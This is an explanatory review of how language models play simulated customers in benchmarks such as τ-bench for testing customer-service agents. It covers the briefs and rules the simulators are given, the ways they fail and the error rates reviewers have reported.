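# Language models as simulated customers for testing and training customer-service agents

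## Why a language model plays the customer

A customer-service agent built on a language model talks to customers in ordinary language and uses software tools to look up or change records, for example to exchange a lamp or cancel a flight. Before releasing one, developers want to test it on hundreds of different requests, and they may want to train it on many thousands of conversations. Recruiting people to play the customer in every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026). Developers therefore often use a second language model as the customer. This simulated customer, also called a user simulator or user proxy, is given a written task that the service agent can't see, and the two exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation.

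### One episode

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the version of this set-up that much later work extends. It covers two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

Each task starts from a brief, a private text that says who the customer is, what they want, what they know and under what conditions they accept an outcome. The service agent never sees the brief. It gets a policy document with the shop's rules, and tools that are the only way to read or change the database. The simulated customer sees the messages but not the tool calls.

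In the first retail task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. According to the brief, he will take a full-size clicky keyboard with no backlight if the shop has none with RGB backlighting. He wants everything dealt with in one go.

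In the published run, the customer opened by asking about a couple of exchanges. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, asked for an email address to verify his identity. The brief contains none, so the customer declined and gave a name and zip code instead, which was enough. He then described the keyboard. The agent fetched the order and the product list, reported that the exact model was unavailable and offered two others. The customer picked the one with no backlight, as the brief prescribes, and confirmed. The agent called the exchange tool, and the order's status changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The customer described the thermostat only after that. The agent found a suitable one and called the tool again, but the tool returned an error because the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent then handed the case to a human.

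An episode is one complete conversation of this kind, including its tool calls. The customer usually ends it by sending a stop signal, a fixed string that the program running the test recognises.

The program then scores only two things: whether the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires, such as the size of a refund. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so one wrong record or missing fact brings the score to 0. Yusuf's episode scored 0 because the database showed an exchange of the keyboard alone. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the agent, which should have collected all the items before calling the tool. Like real customers, the simulated customer did not know this rule when it agreed to a single exchange.

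This comparison makes sense only if there is one right answer. Yao and colleagues therefore worded each brief so that only one final database satisfies both the customer's wishes and the policy, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. An agent can still score 1 after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

The simulated customer words its messages differently on every run, so one brief yields many conversations. Yao and colleagues use this variation to measure consistency with a metric called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If c out of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this estimate over tasks. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has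 a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 15/28 (about 0.54) and a pass^8 of 0. In 2024 the GPT-4o agent had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so most of the variation between runs probably began with the customer. Repetition on this scale is practical because simulating the customer cost only about 23 cents per retail task.

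Later benchmarks keep the basic arrangement. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom business in which the customer also has tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that uses tools to make, modify and cancel bookings.

### Why recorded conversations will not do

A simpler test would be to feed the new agent the customer's lines from a stored conversation, one by one, and check its replies. Researchers tested dialogue systems this way for years, often on MultiWOZ, a public collection of written conversations about topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains. But each stored line answers what the original agent said. If Yusuf's agent had first asked whether he wanted to exchange anything else, the next stored line, in which he picks a keyboard, would no longer be an answer. Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *User Simulation with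 Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*, call this problem a policy mismatch. A system can reply sensibly and still score lower because its reply differs from the expected one.

The effect on scores can be noticeable. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) report that the same dialogue system had a success rate of 85.4% on recorded dialogues and 91.0% with a simulated user who could respond. They attribute the lower figure to the mismatch. That is plausible, but a simulated user may also just be easier to deal with, and when they optimised both the system and the simulator by reinforcement learning, the rate rose to nearly 98%.

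Reusing a simulated user's lines brings back the same problem. *TurnFlow* (2026) compares live simulated users with turns saved from earlier runs. Turns saved from a conversation with a different model raised some scores and lowered others by large amounts, so the results depended partly on which model the simulated user had originally been talking to.

Training on recorded conversations has a related problem, which *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes formally. The recorded histories come from the distribution that an earlier agent produced, but once the new agent is deployed, its own messages will help create a different distribution. For example, if the new agent asks a clumsy question during training, it never sees the confused reply a customer would give.

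Even a full recording of a real customer does not show what that customer would have said to another agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues argue that the customer's intent and constraints carry over to a new conversation. A person or a program still has to turn these into new replies.

### From a stack of goals to a prompt

Simulated customers are older than large language models. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) describe a program they wrote to play a tourist, so that they could train a spoken tourist-information system before anyone had talked to it. Training needed about ten thousand dialogues, but recorded collections typically held about a thousand.

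The program keeps a goal and an agenda. The goal is a pair G = (C, R), where the constraints C are the properties a venue must have and the requests R are the facts the user wants to learn. The agenda is a stack, a list from which the program takes items only off the top. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an act of informing and each request into an act of asking, and places a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn, it pops one or more acts, and the number it pops determines how much initiative the user shows. The program then pushes a new act onto the stack for each item in the system's reply and deletes any acts the reply has made unnecessary.

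In the worked example, a user wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. When the user asks for a bar serving beer, the system misunderstands this as a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program puts two acts on the stack, with a correction on top and the answer "cheap" beneath it. The user therefore says "No, beer please!" first, and holds back the price until the system has checked that it understood. When the system names a bar and its street, the program deletes the requests for a name and an address, leaving the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

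Because the goodbye is at the bottom, the simulated user cannot leave while anything above it is pending, so the data structure ensures both order and completeness. After training on simulated dialogues, the system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations with 40 human subjects.

The drawback is that the program works with acts such as inform(drinks=beer) instead of sentences. Developers have to write the rules that pick an act for each system move, and supply templates or another model to put the acts into words. Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that some simulators of this type also require knowledge of the inner workings of the system under test. A language model needs none of this. It reads and answers the agent's messages in plain text, and varies its wording enough to show whether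 the agent understands the same request put in different ways.

Davidson and colleagues built an early version by prompting alone. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, two example conversations and a new goal, and had it repeatedly write the user's next line until it produced an end-of-dialogue marker. This method lacked the guarantees of the stack, because the entire goal sat in the prompt and the model chose at every turn what to mention and whether to finish. It frequently ended the conversation after the system had met only one or two requests, sometimes repeated itself in a loop, and occasionally pursued things outside its goal. With one dialogue system, the success rate was 48% on goals with one intent and 3% on goals with five.

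Sekulić and colleagues later tested both kinds of simulator on the same dialogue system. An agenda-based simulator reached a completion rate of 0.93, and GPT-3.5, prompted with two examples, reached 0.35. The comparison favours the agenda-based simulator, whose designers had tailored it to that system, and both language models are now old. But *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still lists invented facts, repetition and unfinished goals as the failings of prompted simulators. One remedy Davidson and colleagues proposed was to include in the prompt a record of the goals the user had completed. Keeping such a record was much of the stack's function in agenda-based simulators.

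### Fidelity and realism

A simulated customer can be judged on its fidelity and its realism. Fidelity is how closely it follows its brief and its standing rules, which are the instructions it receives in every task, such as not to invent facts. Realism is how closely its behaviour resembles that of real customers. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) call fidelity in the first sense "functional fidelity" and treat it as adherence to a contract, while Zhou, Hsu and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean resemblance to real users.

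In another τ-bench brief, Mei Kovacs wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. If the agent offers two lamps and only one is dimmer, a simulated customer who skims the list and takes the wrong lamp has departed from the brief, though plenty of real shoppers do the same. A customer can follow the brief exactly while checking both lamps against every condition, writing in complete, courteous sentences and never losing patience, but few real shoppers are like that.

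A test needs fidelity for its score to measure what it appears to measure, and realism for the score to predict how the agent will do with the public. Improving one does not improve the other. Davidson and colleagues found that people pursuing MultiWOZ goals with a dialogue system called Soloist succeeded 71.9% of the time, while a simulator called MetaSim succeeded 80.3% of the time. They count a higher success rate than people achieve against a simulator, since people are often far from efficient with these systems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on τ-bench and concluded that simulated customers are too cooperative and too alike, which makes the agent's job easier.

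### Whose mistake was it?

The lamp episode really took place. When the agent asked for an email address, the customer made one up from its user ID, and the lookup failed. The customer recovered by giving its name and zip code. The agent then listed two lamps as matching the customer's preferences, although one of them was exactly as bright as the lamp Mei already had. The customer chose that lamp and confirmed. The final database did not match the expected one, so the agent failed the task.

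Yao and colleagues use this episode to illustrate an agent that fills in the wrong argument, and the agent did misread the stock list. But it also offered the right lamp, so the conversation could have scored 1 if the customer had compared both lamps with its brief. Yao and colleagues concede that the customer agreed without checking, and reply that real customers vary in skill and that agents should cope with them. This is a fair point about realism, but it doesn't justify the score, because the expected database is based on a customer who acts on the brief.

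Their tally of failures shows how easily the simulated customer's mistakes can go uncounted. Of 115 retail episodes, 40 failed. They attributed four failures to typos or ambiguities in the briefs and the other 36 to the agent, and had no category for a customer who mishandles a sound brief. Such mistakes are not rare. Barres and colleagues report a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with critical errors in 12%.

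The outcome of a conversation seldom shows who caused it. Davidson and colleagues' simulator met 77% of its goals when it added single lines to recorded conversations, but only about a quarter when it talked to live dialogue systems. They attribute much of the drop to the dialogue systems, but a simulator's own errors also accumulate in a live conversation, and the two figures aren't enough to separate these causes. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) address the problem more directly by attributing each failed episode to the agent, the user or the environment.

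Labelling failures misses the simulated customer's errors that help the agent. Jain and Sandhu describe a telecom episode in which the customer gave its name and phone number in its opening message, before the agent asked for either. This spared the agent a step that the task was meant to test, and the agent received full marks.

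## What the simulated customer is given: brief, rules and tools

The language model that plays the customer works from a prompt with two main parts, the standing rules and the brief. The template for *τ²-Bench*, which Barres and colleagues print in full, is a page of guidelines with a slot for the brief at the end. On every turn, the model reads this prompt and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. In some benchmarks it can also use tools of its own, such as controls for a simulated phone's settings.

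### The brief

In τ-bench, a brief is a paragraph of ordinary prose. Barres and colleagues divided the brief into fields, partly to make gaps easier to spot. The table breaks down one of their retail briefs, for a customer called Ivan Hernandez, and gives the likely result of leaving each part out.

| Part of the brief | Ivan's version | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for contact | He wants to know when an order will arrive, and to cancel the air purifier in it if the order has not shipped | The customer has nothing definite to ask for |
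| Known facts | His name, user ID, city and zip code | The agent can't verify him, or he makes up an identifier |
| Unknown facts | His email address, the shipping status, and whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift card refunds | He guesses when the agent asks |
| Fallback conditions | If he can't cancel the purifier alone, he cancels the whole order. If the refund can't go to a gift card, he cancels nothing | He accepts whatever the agent offers |
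| Manner | Polite, brief and firm | He talks in the model's default style |

The known facts have to fit the shop's policy. Its agents verify a customer by email address or by name and zip code, and Ivan knows his name and zip code. The brief also says he has forgotten his email address, to keep the model from making one up, as the simulated customer in the lamp episode did from its user ID. A brief that doesn't mention an email address leaves it to the model whether the customer has one.

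An agent can fail a task because the customer's brief lacks a fallback condition. The shop refunds a cancelled order to the original payment method. Suppose Ivan paid by credit card and wants to cancel only if the refund goes to a gift card, so the expected database still contains his order. If his brief didn't tell him to keep the order when he can't get a gift card refund, he would probably agree to a refund to his credit card. The agent would then cancel the order with his consent and score 0.

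Ivan's brief has a weakness too, because the field for his reason for calling already contains the whole chain of fallbacks, which the instructions then repeat in order. A customer who starts by explaining why he is calling could easily reveal all of it. The brief for an airline customer, Sophia Silva, has a similar flaw. Her instructions cover what to answer if the agent asks whether she wants a one-way ticket, but the one-way flight is already part of her reason for calling. Her instructions also have her drop her second passenger, but only if the price is above $500.

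*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at PayPal in which one small fact in the customer's brief can decide the outcome. One simulated customer, Sarah Cook, wants white running shoes that her account balance will cover, and wants to add money if it is too low. In her brief, she always adds $200 at a time. Her balance is $100, the only running shoes in the catalogue cost $139, and the expected final balance is $300. If the brief omitted the $200, she could sensibly add $50 and end up with the wrong balance.

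Chuang and colleagues separate user facts, which the customer receives, from system facts such as balances and stock. The system facts go to the language models that simulate the tools, track the state of the account and judge the result. Sarah's brief therefore leaves out her balance, so she can't reveal it before the agent has looked it up.

### Removing facts from the scenario

Chuang and colleagues also tested what happens when these facts are missing, running each of 51 test scenarios ten times. A language model checked the conversations and flagged any in which the customer said something inconsistent with its facts, its goal or the agent's replies. It separately flagged any in which a simulated tool returned something that the tool's own facts and the agent's query did not support. With complete scenarios, it flagged the customer in 0.67% of conversations and the tools in 1.33%.

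Chuang and colleagues then randomly deleted 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the user facts or system facts, keeping the same service agent. The customer invented more as it lost user facts, and the tools invented more as they lost system facts. The paper reports these higher rates only in a chart whose scale ends at 30%, so most conversations seem to have stayed free of inventions even when every fact was gone, perhaps because the customer still had its goal.

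The direction of this result is convincing, but the judge's baseline rate of 0.67% is less certain. Two experts checked 50 conversations, and both agreed with the judge about the customer's inventions in 94.7% of cases. At least one expert disagreed in the other 5.3%, which is several times the baseline rate. The experiment also deleted facts without telling the customer which ones were missing, so it can't show how much an explicit list of unknown facts, like Ivan's, would help.

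### Personas and impossible requests

Some briefs include a persona, a short description of the customer's character and abilities. Barres and colleagues wrote two for their telecom tasks. One is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who knows the basic phone settings. The other is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and shares information only when asked. The researchers randomly gave each task one of these personas or none.

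Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. They did about as badly with no persona as with the librarian, or worse. Leaving the persona field empty evidently doesn't produce an average customer. However, each task had only one persona, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

Asking a model to play an unclear customer also seems to make it somewhat more likely to invent information. The default customer in Chuang and colleagues' benchmark is a "power user" who states all the constraints at the start, and its rate of invented information was 0.67%. The rate rose to 1.87% with a confused customer and to 2.75% with an ambiguous customer who leaves out key details at first.

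A brief can also include requests that the agent has to refuse. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had a language model add three sentences to each customer's goal, asking for things that the agent's tools could not do. For example, a customer might want a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no option for seats. All five agent models they tested completed fewer tasks as a result.

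### The standing rules

τ-bench's standing rules require the simulated customer to write one line at a time, give only the information needed for the current step, invent nothing, use its own words, and send the stop signal when its goal is met. Barres and colleagues expanded these rules into longer guidelines. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reproduces nearly the same text for a benchmark in which an AI system builds a service agent that simulated customers then test.

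The simulated customer is told to write one message at a time. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a customer's message is the agent's reply, so without this rule the model might write both sides of the conversation.

The **progressive disclosure** rule is meant to prevent premature disclosure, where the customer gives the agent information before the rules allow it. The older rule limits the customer to what the current step needs. The later guidelines are stricter and make the customer wait until the agent asks for specific information. For example, a customer who expects an identity check could volunteer a zip code under the older rule, but would have to wait to be asked for it under the later guidelines.

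Neither version works well for a second request, since the agent may have no reason to ask about it. Yusuf Rossi kept to one step at a time by not mentioning the thermostat until the agent had exchanged the keyboard. But he also wanted everything handled in one go, which was a good reason to mention both items at the start.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 tasks based on the procedures of a payments company, shows how much withholding information matters. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 43.3% of tasks when it had to get information from a simulated customer, and 70.0% when the opening request contained everything the customer knew. The second condition had no simulated customer, so the difference also includes the effect of any confusion the customer caused.

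The later guidelines tell the simulated customer not to invent information and to treat anything missing from its brief as unknown or unavailable. The rule is clearly aimed at made-up email addresses and order numbers, but applied literally, it is too strict for normal conversation. In one telecom brief, John Smith is calling because his phone has been showing "No Service". In the published run, he adds that he can't make calls or use mobile data. The brief doesn't include this, but it follows from having no service, and few people would call it a lie.

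The simulated customer should paraphrase its brief, since a model can easily recite its instructions. A brief full of "if the agent says" would sound very strange read aloud, and reciting it would reveal conditions that the customer should keep back. But paraphrasing may lose the one detail that identifies the right product.

**Follow the scenario strictly.** This rule targets goal drift, in which the simulated customer skips, reorders, alters or drops parts of what the brief prescribes. It is the least specific of the rules. A customer that accepts a different lamp because the agent recommends it has broken this rule, but it may have done so only to be agreeable.

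The later guidelines give the simulated customer three signals for ending the conversation: one for a completed task, one for a transfer to another agent, and one for a scenario with too little information to continue. The customer can use the third instead of inventing an answer when the brief has a gap. Shi and colleagues also specify that agreeing to an action does not complete it, which bears on when the customer should stop.

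The last sentence of the guidelines calls for both realistic conversations and strict adherence to the instructions. These aims can conflict, as Yusuf's case suggests, and the guidelines do not specify which takes priority. For spoken tasks, Shi and colleagues instead make the customer sound realistic by having it hesitate, restart sentences and spell out identifiers as people do over the phone.

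### Rules about role and knowledge

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses more restrictive rules because its service agents have to understand video. In each of 1,590 tasks, the agent sees a short first-person recording, such as one of someone picking up wine in a shop. The simulated customer gets a written task and a description of what the customer does in the recording. It raises one step of the task per turn, as a later section explains.

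The first of these rules keeps the model in the customer's role by forbidding it to calculate, troubleshoot or interpret policy for the agent. Language models have mostly been trained as assistants and can slip back into that role. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples of a wrong reply, the agent asks whether to confirm an order for green bottles, and the customer offers to "help you process the purchase".

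The same rule affects conditions. Ivan Hernandez moves to his next fallback when the agent tells him that the previous one is impossible. An EgoBench customer must state both branches of a condition at once, such as buying two bottles if the money is enough and one otherwise, and let the agent work out which applies. This tests the agent's reasoning but reduces progressive disclosure.

It isn't always clear when a simulated customer has done reasoning that belongs to the agent. Liu and colleagues give the example of a student with $10 who wants two bottles of water, or one if the money is not enough. In their table of model replies, the agent says the money won't cover two bottles and suggests a bigger budget, and the customer's correct reply is "No, I will buy only one bottle." But in their instructions for checking replies, an almost identical answer fails because the customer should have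 repeated the condition and let the agent decide.

Another rule says the customer must act as if it doesn't know product names, even if the task or the agent mentions one. It has to describe the item instead, so that the agent still needs to identify it from the video. For example, if the agent asks whether the customer means Coca-Cola, the customer should describe the green mineral water again. This makes the test fairer but less realistic, since a real shopper holding a bottle can read its label.

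The descriptions therefore have to be exact. Liu and colleagues require the customer to keep every detail that helps identify an item, including its position in a sequence. If the task refers to the first green bottle the customer points to, the customer must not shorten this to "the green bottle I point to". If the task includes today's date, the customer must copy it word for word. Both requirements limit how freely the customer can paraphrase.

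The customer must also decline alternatives. An agent may suggest a larger bottle that is better value, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept. Real shoppers often do this, but here a change of mind would make the agent fail.

Under the last rule, the customer must assume that any products already in the cart when the conversation begins are there intentionally, and must leave them alone unless the task mentions them. Without this rule, the model playing the customer may see an unexpected carton of milk and assume it is a mistake. If the agent then offers to remove the milk and the customer agrees, the final cart will be wrong even though the agent asked permission.

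One of Liu and colleagues' published dialogues shows how these rules can fail together. The customer has a golden wine bottle in its left hand. According to the description of its actions, it reached for two black bottles with its right hand but then picked up another bottle nearby, whose colour the description does not give. When the agent identified this bottle as a Moscato with a blue cap, the customer corrected the agent and said the bottle was black.

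When the agent asked for the product's name, the customer followed the rule and said it did not know. The agent then added the Moscato anyway, and the customer ended the conversation. The customer had apparently invented the colour, and then either did not recognise the name of the wine it had just rejected or did not check. It did follow the cart rule and did not object to the six bottles of other drinks already in the cart.

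### A phone for the customer to operate

A brief for a customer whose phone has no signal can't easily cover every question a technician might ask. Barres and colleagues therefore gave the customer in their telecom tasks a simulated phone, with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it. A program stores the phone's state and works out the effect of each action.

In John Smith's task, the program turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card before the conversation starts. The brief mentions neither fault, so he can't reveal them before checking the phone. When the agent asked about airplane mode and signal bars, he called a tool that returned the phone's network status, which showed that airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid. He reported that airplane mode was on and that there was no signal, but not the SIM card problem, which the agent had not asked about.

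He then turned off airplane mode at the agent's request, saw that there was still no signal and told the agent. The agent asked about the SIM card, and he checked it, reinserted it when told to and got a full signal. The task counts as solved if the phone is connected at the end. Because the program records every tool call and the phone's state, researchers can check each of his reports and catch any claim to have done something he didn't do, an error discussed in a later section.

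The guidelines need extra rules for these tools. The customer may use a tool only when the agent has requested the action, since a capable model with 30 tools might otherwise repair the phone by itself. It must base its answers on what the tools return. It can't send a message and call a tool in the same turn, and if the agent requests several actions at once, the customer should ask the agent to request them one at a time. The agent sees only the customer's messages, never its tool calls.

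In Barres and colleagues' manual review, the simulated customer made errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations (16%), well below the 40% in retail. They attribute the lower rate to the tools and the constraints of the phone. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, because telecom customers usually have a fault to fix and few products or preferences to weigh. The tools also don't control everything the customer says. John's brief included an instruction to express mild frustration after the first failed attempt, but he only asked what to try next.

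Giving the customer control of the phone also makes the task harder. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Barres and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of guiding a user. The simulated customer's mistakes may account for some of the difference, since 3 of the 50 telecom conversations they reviewed contained a customer error serious enough to prevent success.

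### Approving payments one at a time

In Zhao and colleagues' payment tasks, the customer uses tools to submit documents and approve transactions. Its brief contains an objective, private facts, preferences, supporting materials and an opening request. A shared protocol covers the rest. The customer has ten tools, and the reference solutions average 28.6 customer tool calls per task, alongside 111.8 by the agent.

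An approval applies to one request and its current terms, so the customer has to approve again if the terms change. In one task, the customer first sets a limit of $50 on total fees, but the only workable route costs $60, a $50 review fee plus a $10 charge. The agent has to get explicit consent to the higher limit as well as approval of the transaction, so a general "go ahead" is not enough.

If a message contains both questions and requests for action, the customer answers the factual questions first. It then makes one change, or waits once for an event, reports the actual result and returns control to the agent. If the action fails or the request is unclear, it says so and asks for clarification.

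This order matters because the benchmark also scores the agent's intermediate steps. An agent fails if it tries to make a payment before the customer has approved it, even if the system blocks the attempt and the customer approves the payment later. A customer who approved several requests at once could hide such a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions on the same 50 tasks. The original already told the customer to make one change at a time, but the customer broke the protocol in four tasks. It approved several requests together in two of them and kept using tools before reporting back in the other two. The revised version explained how to handle mixed questions and requests and when to return control, and the customer followed the protocol in all 50 tasks. The improvement is in the expected direction, but chance could explain it, because with only four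 tasks differing, the lowest p-value their statistical test could produce was 0.125, which is the value they report.

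## How simulated customers fail, and how often

A simulated customer can make mistakes even with a complete brief and clear rules. Researchers group these mistakes in different ways, but most fit into eight kinds.

### Eight kinds of failure

Premature disclosure can happen in the first message. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers who open with their full name, email address, order number and order date. They say a real customer is more likely to write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", which leaves the agent to find out who Sarah is and which order she means.

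Simulated customers also invent facts. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose brief says it doesn't have its credit card details. When the agent needs a card to book a flight, the customer makes one up. A customer with a simulated phone can invent actions too. Jain and Sandhu quote one that said it was turning off airplane mode and had "waited a bit", but it never called the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

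An omitted condition is a detail from the brief that the customer never mentions. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a simulated user asks an agent questions about hospital records. One user was supposed to ask how many days had passed since a patient's earliest diagnosis of cerebral artery occlusion. It gave the patient's number but asked how long ago the patient was "diagnosed with something". The agent said it would check the table of diagnoses, and the user ended the conversation without naming the disease.

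Mehri and colleagues give an example of goal drift in which a simulated customer who should return one item and exchange another asks to return both. Other simulated customers move to a fallback too early. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) used a language model to label the errors in failed runs of long tasks. Half of the errors made by an ordinary prompted customer in those runs were goal drift.

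Sometimes a simulated customer gives up its goal because the agent suggests an alternative. In an example from Mehri and colleagues, the agent offers a refund in store credit and the customer accepts, against its goal. This report treats yielding to the agent's suggestions as a separate failure, because the customer may follow its instructions until the agent proposes something else.

A simulated customer can also start acting as the agent. After an agent reported that a patient had received two blood culture tests, one of Lee and colleagues' simulated users listed the search conditions and asked, "Does your request include any other conditions?" Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to write users' messages, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

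The last two failures concern how the conversation ends. In one of Barres and colleagues' retail conversations, the agent asked whether the customer had listed every item to be modified, since the order could be modified only once. The customer confirmed, thanked the agent and included the stop signal in the same message. This is early termination, because the conversation ended before the agent could change anything.

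The opposite mistake is failing to stop. Mehri and colleagues describe customers who keep asking for something they can't have until the conversation reaches its maximum length, so they never get to the rest of their goal. One of Lee and colleagues' users handled a similar situation better. When the agent wrongly reported that a patient had no epilepsy diagnosis, the user asked it to double-check, got the same answer and ended the conversation instead of asking again.

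These kinds of failure overlap. For example, the simulated user who never named the disease also ended the conversation too early, and Lee and colleagues classify the case as missing conditions. The list leaves out breaches of purely formal rules, such as sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, or sounding like an AI assistant.

### Errors that make a task unsolvable

Barres and colleagues call a simulated customer's error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and benign if it doesn't. In most of the critical errors, the customer ended the conversation too early or missed a condition in its brief. In one airline conversation, the customer's brief was to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. The agent said the flight was unavailable and offered to search for others. The customer accepted the offer and sent the stop signal, so the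 transfer never took place.

Whether an error is critical often depends on the task. The lamp customer recovered from inventing an email address, but an invented card number could end up on a booking. Timing also matters, because a customer that names the wrong product can correct itself on the next turn, but if it confirms the wrong change to a retail order, the agent can't modify that order again.

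"Benign" means only that the task can still succeed, so by that standard premature disclosure is usually benign.

### What human reviewers found

For *τ²-Bench*, two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They had the guidelines, the brief, the customer's tools and the full transcript. They checked every customer message for breaches and judged whether it continued the conversation naturally. The table gives their counts.

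| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors | 20 (40%) | 47 (47%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical errors | 6 (12%) | 13 (13%) | 3 (6%) |
| Turn-structure violations | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Missing constraints | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Ungrounded references | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Premature stops | 3 | 2 | 8 |

An ungrounded reference is a detail that the simulated customer invents or misstates, such as a payment method. Missing constraints include fallback requests that the simulated customer never makes, such as asking for another version of a product when the preferred colour is out of stock.

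More than half of the retail errors were turn-structure violations, which are usually benign. It isn't clear what these violations were, because Barres and colleagues' example is a customer who mixes a tool call with a message, and their retail customers have no tools.

The telecom errors were all the same mistake. The customer sent the signal for a transfer to another agent when it agreed to be transferred, before the agent had made the transfer. This matters only in tasks where the agent is supposed to transfer the customer, which is why just three of the eight were critical. (One caption in the paper says that telecom had no critical errors, but the table below it and the main text both give three.)

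Barres and colleagues give three examples of critical errors, one from each domain. In all three, the simulated customer agrees to something and ends the conversation in the same message. Three examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model tends to treat agreeing to an action as completing it.

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, found far fewer critical errors in a banking benchmark. For each of 97 tasks, they sampled two conversations, each with a different service agent. Two annotators with customer-service expertise labelled every customer message. Only 4 of the 194 conversations (2.1%) contained a critical error. GPT-5.2 played the customer, and the briefs prescribed its reactions at important points. For example, if the agent froze all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer would say that one had turned up in a jacket pocket.

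The newer model and the more detailed briefs may both have helped, but the review can't separate their effects. The agents failed at least about three-quarters of the tasks, so some simulated customers may never have reached the later parts of their briefs, where they could have made mistakes.

Mehri and colleagues examined about 50 conversations in which much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played the customer. They attributed 33% of the failures to forgetting or confusing parts of the goal, 23% to contradicting the brief, 21% to stopping too early or too late, 12% to running out of turns, and 11% to focusing on one part of the goal and neglecting the rest.

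Lee and colleagues used a language model to check every finished conversation, and reran it if the simulated user had made an error. Omitted conditions caused 41.8% of these re-runs, premature endings 19.5%, departures from the instructions 15.6% and violations of conversational style 15.4%. Other errors, such as revealing information the user shouldn't have, caused the remaining 7.7%.

For *VitaBench*, Meituan's LongCat team (2025) had two annotators rate 100 conversations about food delivery, local services and travel. The simulated customer scored an average of 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the information it was given. The team also examined 76 criteria that a service agent had failed to meet, and attributed seven of these failures (9.2%) to the simulated customer.

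### Why the figures aren't comparable

The 40% for *τ²-Bench*'s retail tasks is the number of errors divided by the number of conversations. The 41.8% for the hospital benchmark is the share of re-runs caused by one type of error, which does not depend on how many conversations the checker rejected, so the two figures aren't comparable. Mehri and colleagues' percentages are also shares of this kind. The 2.1% in *τ-Knowledge* is a rate per conversation, but it covers only critical errors, so the comparable figure is the 12% for retail.

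The samples are small, so the error rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of critical errors is about 6% to 24% in retail, 2% to 16% in telecom and 1% to 5% for the banking customers in *τ-Knowledge*. The banking customers probably made critical errors less often than the retail ones, but the telecom and banking rates could be the same.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. GPT-4.1 played the customer in both *τ²-Bench* and *VitaBench*. The *τ²-Bench* review found 40 to 47 errors per 100 retail or airline conversations, while the *VitaBench* review gave it a nearly perfect score. The tasks differ, but the reviewers also applied different standards. The Meituan team treats a customer who says "prefer non-spicy food" instead of "cannot eat spicy" as a natural variation that makes the dialogue more realistic. A stricter reviewer could count this as an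 error because it turns a requirement into a preference, which an agent may reasonably override.

Lee and colleagues are also stricter in requiring simulated users to ask the agent to double-check its answer before leaving. One user asked how patients took a heart drug, got the answer and ended the conversation. The checker rejected the whole episode because the user hadn't asked the agent to double-check. Few people would call that a failure, and the other reviews have no equivalent.

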